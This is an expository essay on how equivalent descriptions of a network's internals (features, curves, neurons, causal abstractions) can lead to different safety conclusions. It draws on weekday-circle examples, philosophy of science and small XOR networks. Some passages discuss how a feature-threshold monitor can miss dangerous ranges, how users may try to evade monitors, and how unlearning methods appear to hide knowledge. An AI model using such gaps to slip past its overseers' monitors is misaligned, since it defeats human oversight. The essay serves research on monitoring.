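# When equivalent descriptions of a neural network's mechanism lead to different safety conclusions

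## Features, curves and neurons as descriptions of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work on the inside. Researchers record the numbers a network computes as it produces an answer and try to work out what they represent. Often more than one description fits. A standard example is how language models represent the days of the week. When researchers average a model's internal states for each day and plot the seven averages on a suitable plane, the points lie in calendar order around a circle. This can be described as seven features, one of which is switched on by a sentence about Monday, or as a single position on a circle, with Tuesday about a seventh of a turn past Monday. Both descriptions fit the seven points, but they differ on whether the arcs between them are meaningful positions (late Monday, perhaps) or empty space. Gupta, Fruengel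 and Heimersheim (2026) tested the two descriptions on open models in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded in favor of seven separate states.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of *d* numbers for each token, called the activation, where *d* is often several thousand. Each activation is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map, so activation space has directions, distances and curves.

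A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running total *h* is the residual stream, and two kinds of component add their outputs to it. Attention heads (the Attn term) move information between tokens. For example, a head at the word "her" can retrieve information that earlier layers stored at "she". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to *d* numbers. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

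Every component adds its output, so an activation is a sum of contributions. The descriptions below differ in how they divide that sum into terms.

### Concepts as directions

Much of the field starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space, and that the activation for an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

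$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

The weight α<sub>i</sub> is the strength of concept *i* in that input. Only a few weights differ from zero at any one token, because most concepts the model knows are irrelevant there. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak form only some. Two findings support the hypothesis. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. They list a growing set of representations that no single direction describes well, which is evidence against the strong form.

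The word "linear" has caused some confusion because it conflates two claims, as Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature that represents the days of the week as a circle violates the first claim but can still satisfy the second, which Olah considered much deeper. Most existing methods can be adapted to features with several dimensions, but a large part of the theory would have to be rebuilt if features did not add.

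A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model deals with far more than *d* concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, of which high-dimensional spaces have a great many. This causes some interference between concepts, which stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, a single neuron will usually help encode several unrelated concepts. Researchers do find many such "polysemantic" neurons, but they are limited evidence for the hypothesis because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

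With more directions than dimensions, no ordinary change of coordinates will recover the list of concepts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation *x* into a long list *z* of *c* numbers, with *c* usually much larger than *d*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, training looks for the matrices *W* and *D* that minimise

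$$\|x - zD\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW),$$

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more entries of *z* differ from zero, and λ sets how much error the SAE may trade for a shorter list. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of *z* is either off or on to some positive degree. Each row of *D* is a direction of length one in activation space: a dictionary feature. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

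This formula rewards efficient reconstruction and has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the most efficient set of parts is also the one the network uses. When a concept lies on a curve, an efficient set may consist of many features that each cover one short stretch, an arrangement called tiling.

### Concepts as positions on a curve

Temperatures, dates and colours vary smoothly, and it would be odd for a network to keep a separate direction for every value. A feature manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface in activation space on which such a quantity has its place. Bhalla and colleagues write its points as

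$$m(\theta) = \gamma(\theta)\,V + b.$$

Here θ holds the intrinsic coordinates, which specify a point's position on the manifold. The rows of *V* span the flat subspace that contains the manifold, *b* shifts it away from the origin, and γ gives its shape. The manifold's intrinsic dimension can differ from the dimension of the subspace. For example, an ideal weekday circle has γ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), so its intrinsic dimension is one (a single angle), while its subspace has dimension two.

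In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. The model represents the count along a one-dimensional curve that twists through a subspace of about six dimensions. They explain the twisting as a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, which would take up too many dimensions, and placing all the counts on a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. They also found that ten dictionary features describe the same curve well, and they call the two descriptions "dual interpretations".

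In practice, "manifold" means a curved structure that activations appear to lie on or near. Nobody has shown that real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition, and Bhalla and colleagues concede that the word is used partly out of convention and partly out of hope.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weekday circle and proposed a test for features that need more than one dimension. It defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be reducible in the first way. Breeds of dog might be reducible in the second, if each breed has its own direction, since a token that names a poodle does not also name a beagle. A feature that cannot be split in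 either way is irreducibly multi-dimensional. Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored candidates by how closely they met it.

To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE features that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from each group alone, and examined the results. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

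In the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to the angle of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, so position in the plane carried most of the information the models needed for the arithmetic.

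It is harder to say whether the circle is continuous. Olah had said it would count as evidence if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a day lies slightly towards the previous day and "very late" slightly towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size. These results remove much of the support for reading this circle as continuous. As Gupta and colleagues note, they do not necessarily apply to temperature or colour, because weekdays have only seven values.

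The circular order itself is undisputed and easily explained. Months that are close in the calendar appear in similar contexts, as Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* points out, and a model trained to predict text learns this pattern. (Goodfire is an interpretability company and a leading advocate of the geometric view.) But if the statistics of text are enough to produce a circle, we can infer little from the circle about how the model uses it.

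### The network's own neurons

Neurons are part of the network, whereas dictionary features come from a second model and manifolds come from fitted curves. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how an MLP neuron, when it fires, adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Each neuron therefore has its own direction. There is reason to think this direction matters, because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes distinguished by the computation. The residual stream has no such axes, and its coordinates could be rotated without disturbing the computation.

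Much of the field turned to SAEs because of polysemantic neurons, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. But the evidence on sparsity is mixed. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged, and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the weekday example, a description in neurons would list which ones fire at "Monday" and what each adds, without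 mentioning a circle or seven dictionary entries.

### Reading and changing activations

Researchers check all of these descriptions with the same few experiments. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. It can show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it or what shape the representation has. For example, a linear probe predicted the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), although the model represents the count along a curve. Ablation sets a neuron, direction or subspace to zero or to its average and measures what the model then does worse. Patching copies all or part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes to match the copied part, that part had a causal role.

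Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. The usual method adds a fixed vector *v* to an activation *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α is the chosen strength. For instance, one can make a truthfulness vector by averaging the activations for a set of true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones. Steering along a curved manifold differs in that the direction has to change to follow the curve.

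### From a description to a safety conclusion

People who work on AI safety want these descriptions for practical purposes, each of which requires a different kind of safety conclusion. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations.

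- An intervention is a change to the model: subtract this direction during use, and the model will stop flattering its users.
- A choice of monitor settles what to watch: raise an alarm whenever this feature passes a threshold.
- A risk judgment is a verdict on the model as a whole: it no longer has the knowledge to help with a cyberattack, so the company can release it.

Shone and Dunlap tried neurons for all three purposes. As steering vectors, neurons did about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually fell short of classifiers trained on labelled examples. On risk, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they examined, which aim to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was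 gone.

In that case, examining the network's internals corrected a conclusion drawn from its behavior. A harder case arises when two descriptions of the internals fit all existing measurements but lead to different interventions or monitors, or when one makes the model look safer than the other does. Which description should a developer act on, and what evidence would justify the choice?

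## How equivalent descriptions can give different advice

Researchers use the word "equivalent" for relations of very different strength. It can mean that two descriptions are interchangeable, like the same recipe in grams and in ounces. If a set of features and a curve were equivalent descriptions of a network in this sense, a developer could act on either. But two descriptions called equivalent can also fit every measurement so far and imply different results if someone changed the network. They can even contain all the same facts and still lead people to try different things first.

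### Three grades of equivalence

Two descriptions are observationally equivalent if they fit all observations so far equally well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the example of violent video games. Suppose children who play them more are also more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. All three accounts fit the correlation, but banning the games would reduce aggression only if the games cause it.

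Two descriptions are interventionally equivalent if they also predict the same result for every intervention under consideration. The three accounts of video games are not equivalent in this sense if the interventions include a ban, because they predict different results for it. This grade of equivalence always depends on which interventions are listed, so two descriptions that agree on the whole list may still disagree about an intervention nobody considered.

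Full intertranslation is stricter still. It requires a systematic way to translate every statement in one description into the other, and back, without making any true statement false. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018), a review of the philosophical debate, gives Newton's *Principia* in Latin and in English as its simplest example.

Much of the literature on underdetermination goes back to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century. Duhem argued that no hypothesis can be tested alone. Predictions also depend on assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, assumed that there was another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed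 from its predicted orbit, they again looked for another planet but found none, because the error was in Newton's theory. W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge.

The same difficulty arises when an experiment on a network fails. Suppose a researcher subtracts a "flattery" feature and the model still flatters its users. The researcher may have subtracted the wrong direction, or the right one at the wrong layer or strength. Flattery may not correspond to a direction at all. The model may also have a second route to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues list this among the main limits of the field, because researchers who find one real causal pathway cannot easily show that there are no others.

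Duhem also saw that a single body of evidence can support several rival theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with curve fitting, where infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Similarly, a circle, a seven-sided polygon and seven isolated points all fit the seven weekday averages equally well. More sentences about the same seven days would make the averages more precise without helping us choose between these shapes.

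Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In some cases, no possible evidence could decide between two theories. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. But a physicist can decline to say which is true without affecting the rest of the theory. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin added that a judgment of equivalence holds only for a particular state of science, because new instruments and background knowledge may separate theories that older methods could not. Kyle Stanford considers temporary underdetermination, where the evidence available so far doesn't decide between theories, the more serious problem. He argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly accepted one theory when their evidence also supported a very different one that nobody had yet thought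 of. Philip Kitcher's reply to general worries of this kind is that someone has to produce a rival theory before it can threaten anyone's confidence. In interpretability the rivals already exist, so Kitcher's reply does little to address the worry there. Laudan and Leplin's point is more encouraging, since researchers can often make a new measurement on a neural network in an afternoon.

Philosophers who study theoretical equivalence ask when two theories are really the same theory. Newton's mechanics derives a body's acceleration from the forces on it, while Lagrange's version of 1788 derives the body's motion from a single function related to its energy. The two agree in standard cases, and philosophers still debate whether Lagrange proposed a new theory. Most of them think two theories can make the same predictions and still be different. For example, Bohmian mechanics arguably makes the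 same predictions as standard quantum theory, but its particles always have definite positions, and few people regard the two as the same theory.

Clark Glymour, beginning with *Theoretical Realism and Theoretical Equivalence* (1970), proposed a stricter criterion, now called definitional equivalence. Take a theory and add a new term *p* to its vocabulary, with a definition in terms the theory already has:

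$$\forall x\,(p(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)).$$

This means that *p* applies to a thing exactly when the condition φ does. It enlarges the vocabulary without adding any claim about the world. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can define all of the other's terms in this way and the two enlarged theories then prove the same sentences. Philosophers have since proposed looser and stricter criteria. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) places definitional equivalence near the strict end of the range, just below logical equivalence.

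John Norton has argued that the gap between the grades is narrower than it looks. Showing that two theories agree on all possible evidence requires matching each situation in one theory with a situation in the other. Norton thinks that theories that can be matched this completely are probably the same theory, or else one of them contains something superfluous. If he is right, fully equivalent descriptions are rarely real and lasting rivals, and most cases in interpretability involve descriptions that only look equivalent because nobody has tested them far enough. The stronger relation would be hard to prove anyway, because Glymour's criterion applies to theories with an exact vocabulary and exact axioms, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

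Even when two descriptions translate perfectly into each other, they can lead researchers to try different changes. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Richard Feynman said that theories that agree in all their predictions are scientifically indistinguishable but "not psychologically identical" for a physicist looking for new laws, because each suggests different modifications. In his own formulation of electrodynamics, for example, it was natural to give an infinitely sharp function a small width, which made the calculated correction to an electron's mass finite. The standard formulation offered no such obvious change.

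Feynman thought this was a reason to keep many formulations in use, so that physicists as a group would make a wider range of guesses. A safety team looking for things to test can benefit in the same way. But when the team has to choose a monitor, it may use the first idea that a description brings to mind.

### Classes and scales in psychology

Psychologists have had a similar problem for decades. They want to know whether depression, for instance, is a category that some people belong to or a scale on which everyone has a position. They cannot observe either directly, so they give people a questionnaire and look at which answers go together.

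A factor model assumes a scale. Each person has a position η, and the answer to item *i* is that position multiplied by a number λ<sub>i</sub>, plus independent noise. If η has a variance of one, the covariance between two items, which measures how far their answers rise and fall together, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

A latent class model, called a latent profile model when the answers are numbers, assumes groups. Suppose that a share *p* of people belong to one class and the rest to another, that the two classes differ by Δ<sub>i</sub> in their average answer to item *i*, and that answers within a class are unrelated. Then

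$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = p(1-p)\,\Delta_i \Delta_j.$$

Both formulas multiply one number for each item, so they give identical covariances if λ<sub>i</sub> equals √(p(1−p)) times Δ<sub>i</sub>. For example, two classes of equal size that differ by two points on every item produce a covariance of 1 between any two items, and so does a single scale with every λ equal to 1. More generally, *k* + 1 classes can produce the same covariances as *k* scales. David Bartholomew's textbook *Latent Variable Models and Factor Analysis* (1987) and Molenaar and von Eye's *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994) are standard references on this equivalence.

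If patients fall into two classes, a clinic needs a test that sorts them, and a borderline result is a measurement error to reduce. If illness varies along a scale, someone has to choose a cut-off, and people just below it are almost as ill as people just above it. The best cut-off depends on the consequences of treating too many people or too few. According to *Categories and Dimensions*, a review of the problem, researchers often choose between the two descriptions based on personal preference or the tradition of their discipline, and so end up with spurious categories or dimensions.

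*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* simulated 200 people answering ten questionnaire items, each person in one of four unordered classes. The classes imitated careless ways of filling in a form, such as giving nearly the same answer throughout. The data had high internal consistency and fitted a single-factor model perfectly. An analyst who looked only at the fit would have wrongly concluded that the questionnaire measured some continuous trait.

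But covariances are only a summary of the data. Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model*, compared the two kinds of model on the full distribution of answers and found that they generally differed. For example, a model with two bell-shaped classes matched the observed variances but underestimated the covariances. The equivalence therefore holds for covariances but can fail for the full distribution. A plot of seven weekday averages is also only a summary, because averaging removes the scatter that would show whether any activations lie between the days.

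*Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the statistical methods and concluded that kinds and continua are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities. Some models sort people into classes and also place them on a scale within each class. On other accounts, a disorder is continuous in some people and categorical in others. A network could likewise represent a quantity in clusters along a curve.

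### Seven days on a circle

This numerical version of the weekday example uses invented values, not measurements of any model. The seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, so neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Each day has a feature that points from the centre towards it. A feature's value is the dot product of its direction with the activation, which is the length of the activation times the cosine of the angle between them. The feature fires when this value exceeds 0.5, and its output is then the value itself.

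Every activation on the circle has length one, so a feature fires whenever the activation is within 60 degrees of its day. At least two features therefore fire at every point. For an activation 20 degrees past Monday, the Monday feature has a value of 0.94 and the Tuesday feature 0.85, while the other five do not fire. Only one point in the plane has both of those values, so we can calculate the angle from the two values and the two values from the angle. This is a small case of full intertranslation. In Glymour's terms, "the Monday feature fires" is defined as "the angle is within 60 degrees of Monday".

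To steer the network from Monday to Thursday, a person who thinks in features would subtract the Monday direction and add the Thursday direction, while a person who thinks in angles would rotate the activation by 154 degrees. Both methods arrive at Thursday at full strength, but they produce different activations at other strengths.

| Strength | Adding the difference between the days | Rotating around the circle |
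|---|---|---|
| Half | Length 0.22, no feature fires | Length 1, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Full | Length 1, at Thursday | Length 1, at Thursday |
| One and a half | Length 1.96, 6 degrees past Thursday | Length 1, midway between Friday and Saturday |

The half-strength case is the midpoint of a straight line through the inside of the circle. It points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is so short that its largest dot product with any day is only 0.20. No feature fires on the middle 47 percent of that line.

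### Where the advice comes apart

The translation between features and angles relied on the activation being on the circle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. Here the examples are the activations that ordinary sentences about weekdays produce, which lie on the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is off the circle, and the two descriptions disagree about it. According to the features, it represents no day, while according to the angle, it faintly represents the boundary between Tuesday and Wednesday. The network's behaviour there depends on how its later layers read the plane, which we cannot determine from natural activations alone. A safety team cannot ignore such points, because steering produces them and an attacker may look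 for them.

Each description also makes some interventions seem more natural than others. A researcher working from a list of features would naturally add, subtract or delete one. To delete Monday, they would typically remove the part of every activation that lies along the Monday direction, which flattens the circle's whole plane onto a single line. An activation at Tuesday then has a dot product of 0.76 with Wednesday and only 0.61 with Tuesday, so deleting Monday has made Tuesday look more like Wednesday. A researcher who started from the circle would not expect to remove one day without affecting the others. They would instead move the activation along the curve or remove the whole plane. In a real model, the days may have further directions of their own outside the plane, which would limit the damage.

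Thresholds cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose a developer monitors the Monday feature and, to avoid false alarms, raises an alarm only above 0.9. On the circle, this covers 25.8 degrees on each side of Monday, about a seventh of the whole. That seems right if there are seven separate days and the dangerous one is Monday. But if the danger is a range of positions, say within 40 degrees of Monday, the monitor misses about a third of it. A threshold of 0.77 would cover the range. The developer had the necessary information in the feature's value, but it was lost when someone summarised that value as "Monday" or "not Monday".

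The last row of the table shows how the two descriptions lead people to expect different results in cases they haven't tested. Suppose a team has tried only full-strength steering, where the two methods give the same result. If it thinks in features, it will expect a stronger push to produce a more emphatic Thursday, but if it thinks in angles, it will expect the push to reach the weekend. Expectations also differ for new inputs such as "late on Monday night", which has its own place only if the circle is continuous.

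These disagreements call for different remedies. Descriptions that disagree about off-manifold activations or untested strengths make different predictions, so they were never fully equivalent, and an experiment can show which one predicts better. Preferred interventions and thresholds can differ even when the translation between descriptions is perfect, so more data will not help, but translating the planned intervention will. A developer who plans to delete a feature can easily work out what the deletion does to the curve, and one who plans a cut-off can easily work out which stretch of the curve it covers.

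### How far data can settle a mechanism

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that problems of this kind are normal in research that infers mechanisms from large observational datasets. Researchers usually observe only proxies for the causes they care about, and many incompatible mechanisms produce the same proxies. The data identify the answer to a question, such as what a particular intervention would do, only if every mechanism that would generate the observed data distribution gives the same answer.

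If two mechanisms in the set give different answers, any rule for choosing one answer from the data will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them, no matter how much data of the same kind is collected. Both mechanisms generate the same distribution of data, so the probability that the rule gives a particular answer is the same under both. The probabilities of the two answers add up to at most one, so at least one answer has a probability of at most one half, and the rule fails at least half the time when that answer is correct.

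McCormick expects the problem to be worse with many variables, because real data then fill only a thin part of the possible space. Mechanisms can agree closely in that part and differ sharply everywhere else. This description fits language model activations well, since they have thousands of dimensions and natural inputs reach only some regions of that space.

The paper also shows that mechanisms that fit the same evidence can imply interventions of different sizes. A hidden quantity *S* and its logarithm can represent the same evidence equally well if the assumed measurement process changes to match. But "increase it by one unit" means adding one to *S* if the mechanism uses *S*, and multiplying *S* by a constant if it uses the logarithm. The data establish only the properties that stay the same under such a change of scale. Similarly, when interpretability researchers steer a model with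 a strength of 1 or 2, the meaning of those numbers depends on the coordinates they choose.

McCormick's worked example is Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants with two contrasting traits, and in the second generation the four combinations appeared in a ratio of 9:3:3:1. A theory of inheritance explains this ratio, but so does an implausible rival that treats shape and colour as two coin flips, each with a three-quarters chance of the more common form. Telling them apart requires a different cross. In a simulation, McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on data from the original cross alone and 60 on data that included several labelled crosses, then asked both groups to predict the offspring of one further type of cross. Among the best-performing networks, the average disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second. The second group's closer agreement is unsurprising,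 because its training data included examples of that type of cross. The simulation illustrates the argument, which rests mainly on the proof.

How much of this applies to neural networks is debatable. Mendel could not see genes, but a researcher with full access to a model can read and change every weight and activation. McCormick recommends collecting data that would look different under rival mechanisms, especially data from interventions, and this is easier with neural networks than in most sciences. Researchers can still be uncertain which higher-level description of the computation to give, and exhaustive searches of very small networks have shown that full access does not always remove that uncertainty.

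McCormick argues that preferring the simplest description rests on an assumption, and that anyone who does so should state which kind of simplicity they mean. In the weekday example, one angle is simpler than seven features if we count numbers, but a list with two or three active entries out of seven is simpler if we want a sum of a few fixed directions. A sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards the second kind of simplicity, so getting a list of features from one is weak evidence against a curve.

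The best objection to McCormick is that we don't need the one true mechanism. We study mechanisms to answer particular questions, and if two mechanisms lead to the same answer, they are equivalent for that question and we can use either. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view of neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They reject the idea that a network has a single correct decomposition into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and they choose the level that suits the problem without treating any one as the real one. Williams and colleagues argue that we should likewise judge decompositions of a network by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context.

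McCormick accepts most of this. He agrees that two mechanisms are equivalent for a question if they give the same answer to it, and that partial evidence can justify provisional action. He objects to explanations that go further than the question required and present the extra detail as established. He recommends that researchers separate conclusions that hold under every mechanism compatible with the evidence from those that hold under only some. For the invented weekday network, "this swap turns Monday into Thursday" is a conclusion of the first kind, and "half of this swap gives the middle of the week" is one of the second.

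The objection is convincing when a developer can say in advance what the question is. If the plan is to replace one day with another at full strength, on ordinary text, either description will do. In safety work, developers often can't specify the question in advance. A company may validate a monitor on ordinary conversations and then rely on it against users trying to evade it, or on a later version of the model. The earlier evidence that the two descriptions were equivalent may not cover these new uses.

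## Exhaustive checks in small networks

In a network with a handful of neurons, a computer can list every explanation of a given kind and test each one, whereas in a large language model researchers can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of. For some slightly larger networks, researchers can prove how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for. If the usual tests can single out one explanation, they should do so in these small networks, where the task is fully known and every part of the network can be inspected. In most of the cases below, several explanations pass the tests, and sometimes thousands do.

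### Swapping one variable

Many of the tests come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The algorithm reaches its answer through intermediate variables. A network implements the algorithm if each variable corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part affects the output in the same way as changing the variable.

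*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One possible algorithm adds *x* and *y*, stores the result in a variable *S*, and then adds *z*. Researchers can test it with an interchange intervention:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Here the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 5 + 7 + 4.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give *S* the value it has on the source. That value is 12, so the algorithm returns 12 + 3 = 15.
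3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold *S*.
4. Run the network on the base, overwriting those activations with the recorded ones.
5. Compare the outputs. If the network also returns 15, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair.

If the same activations held *y* + *z* instead, the network would return 1 + 11 = 12. The two algorithms give identical answers on every ordinary input but can give different answers after the swap. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares candidate algorithms like these layer by layer in GPT-2.

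One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes as a graded measure of abstraction. For an algorithm *A* with variable *S*, a network *N* with a matching part *V*, and a set *X* of inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) = N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big].$$

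The arrow means "set to the value it has on source *s*", and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a stricter test than a probe, because swapping activations that the rest of the network ignores would leave the output unchanged. An IIA of 1 means the algorithm and the network are interventionally equivalent, but only for swaps between activations that real inputs produce. A different algorithm could also score 1.

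### Every explanation of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this one leave only one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), which means "at least one input is 1, but not both".

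They searched for explanations using both common methods. In the circuit-first search, they tested each sub-network by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then listed every assignment of logical operations to neurons that fitted the neurons' activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR, tried every assignment of its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and kept those with an IIA of 1.

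| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits do so perfectly |
| What do the neurons of a circuit compute? | 536 consistent readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the algorithms tested reach an IIA of 1 |
| Where are the algorithm's variables? | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms |

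In total, more than 45,000 explanations of the network pass every test applied to them. That number overstates the disagreement among them, as detailed results for another XOR network of the same size show. In that second network, 4 of 56 possible formulas passed. One combines "A or B" with "not both". Another combines "both" with "neither" and negates the result. These two formulas use the same two neurons and differ only in which activation level counts as 1, so each translates exactly into the other. The remaining two formulas add a redundant step. Some of the different placements arise because two neurons both carry "A or B", and having two copies of a variable is not a contradiction.

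Other differences are more serious. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in this network. Two of its neurons have three activation levels, for zero, one or two inputs on. Depending on where a researcher puts the cutoff between high and low, each neuron computes either "not both" or "neither", and either reading gives a consistent account of the whole circuit. The readings conflict because the cutoff forces a graded quantity into two categories. A description that kept all three levels would cover both, since each neuron tracks how many inputs are on.

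Some readings disagree only about cases that no input produces. In one reading, the output neuron computes "not P", where P is the value of an earlier neuron. In another, it computes "Q and not P", where Q is the value of a different neuron. These operations differ only when P and Q are both off, which none of the four inputs causes. A researcher who switched both off by hand would rely on a part of the description that no ordinary data had tested.

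Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because several candidates were equally simple or nearly so, and they see no good reason to dismiss an entirely different account for having one extra neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also take seriously the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict or control the behaviour in question. But the number of circuits still matters to a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, because another circuit may produce it after one is gone.

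### When the translation does the work

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to sit in particular neurons. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first translate the activation into new coordinates. *Distributed alignment search*, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns a translation φ that makes the IIA as high as possible. To perform a swap, it translates the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and translates back:

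$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

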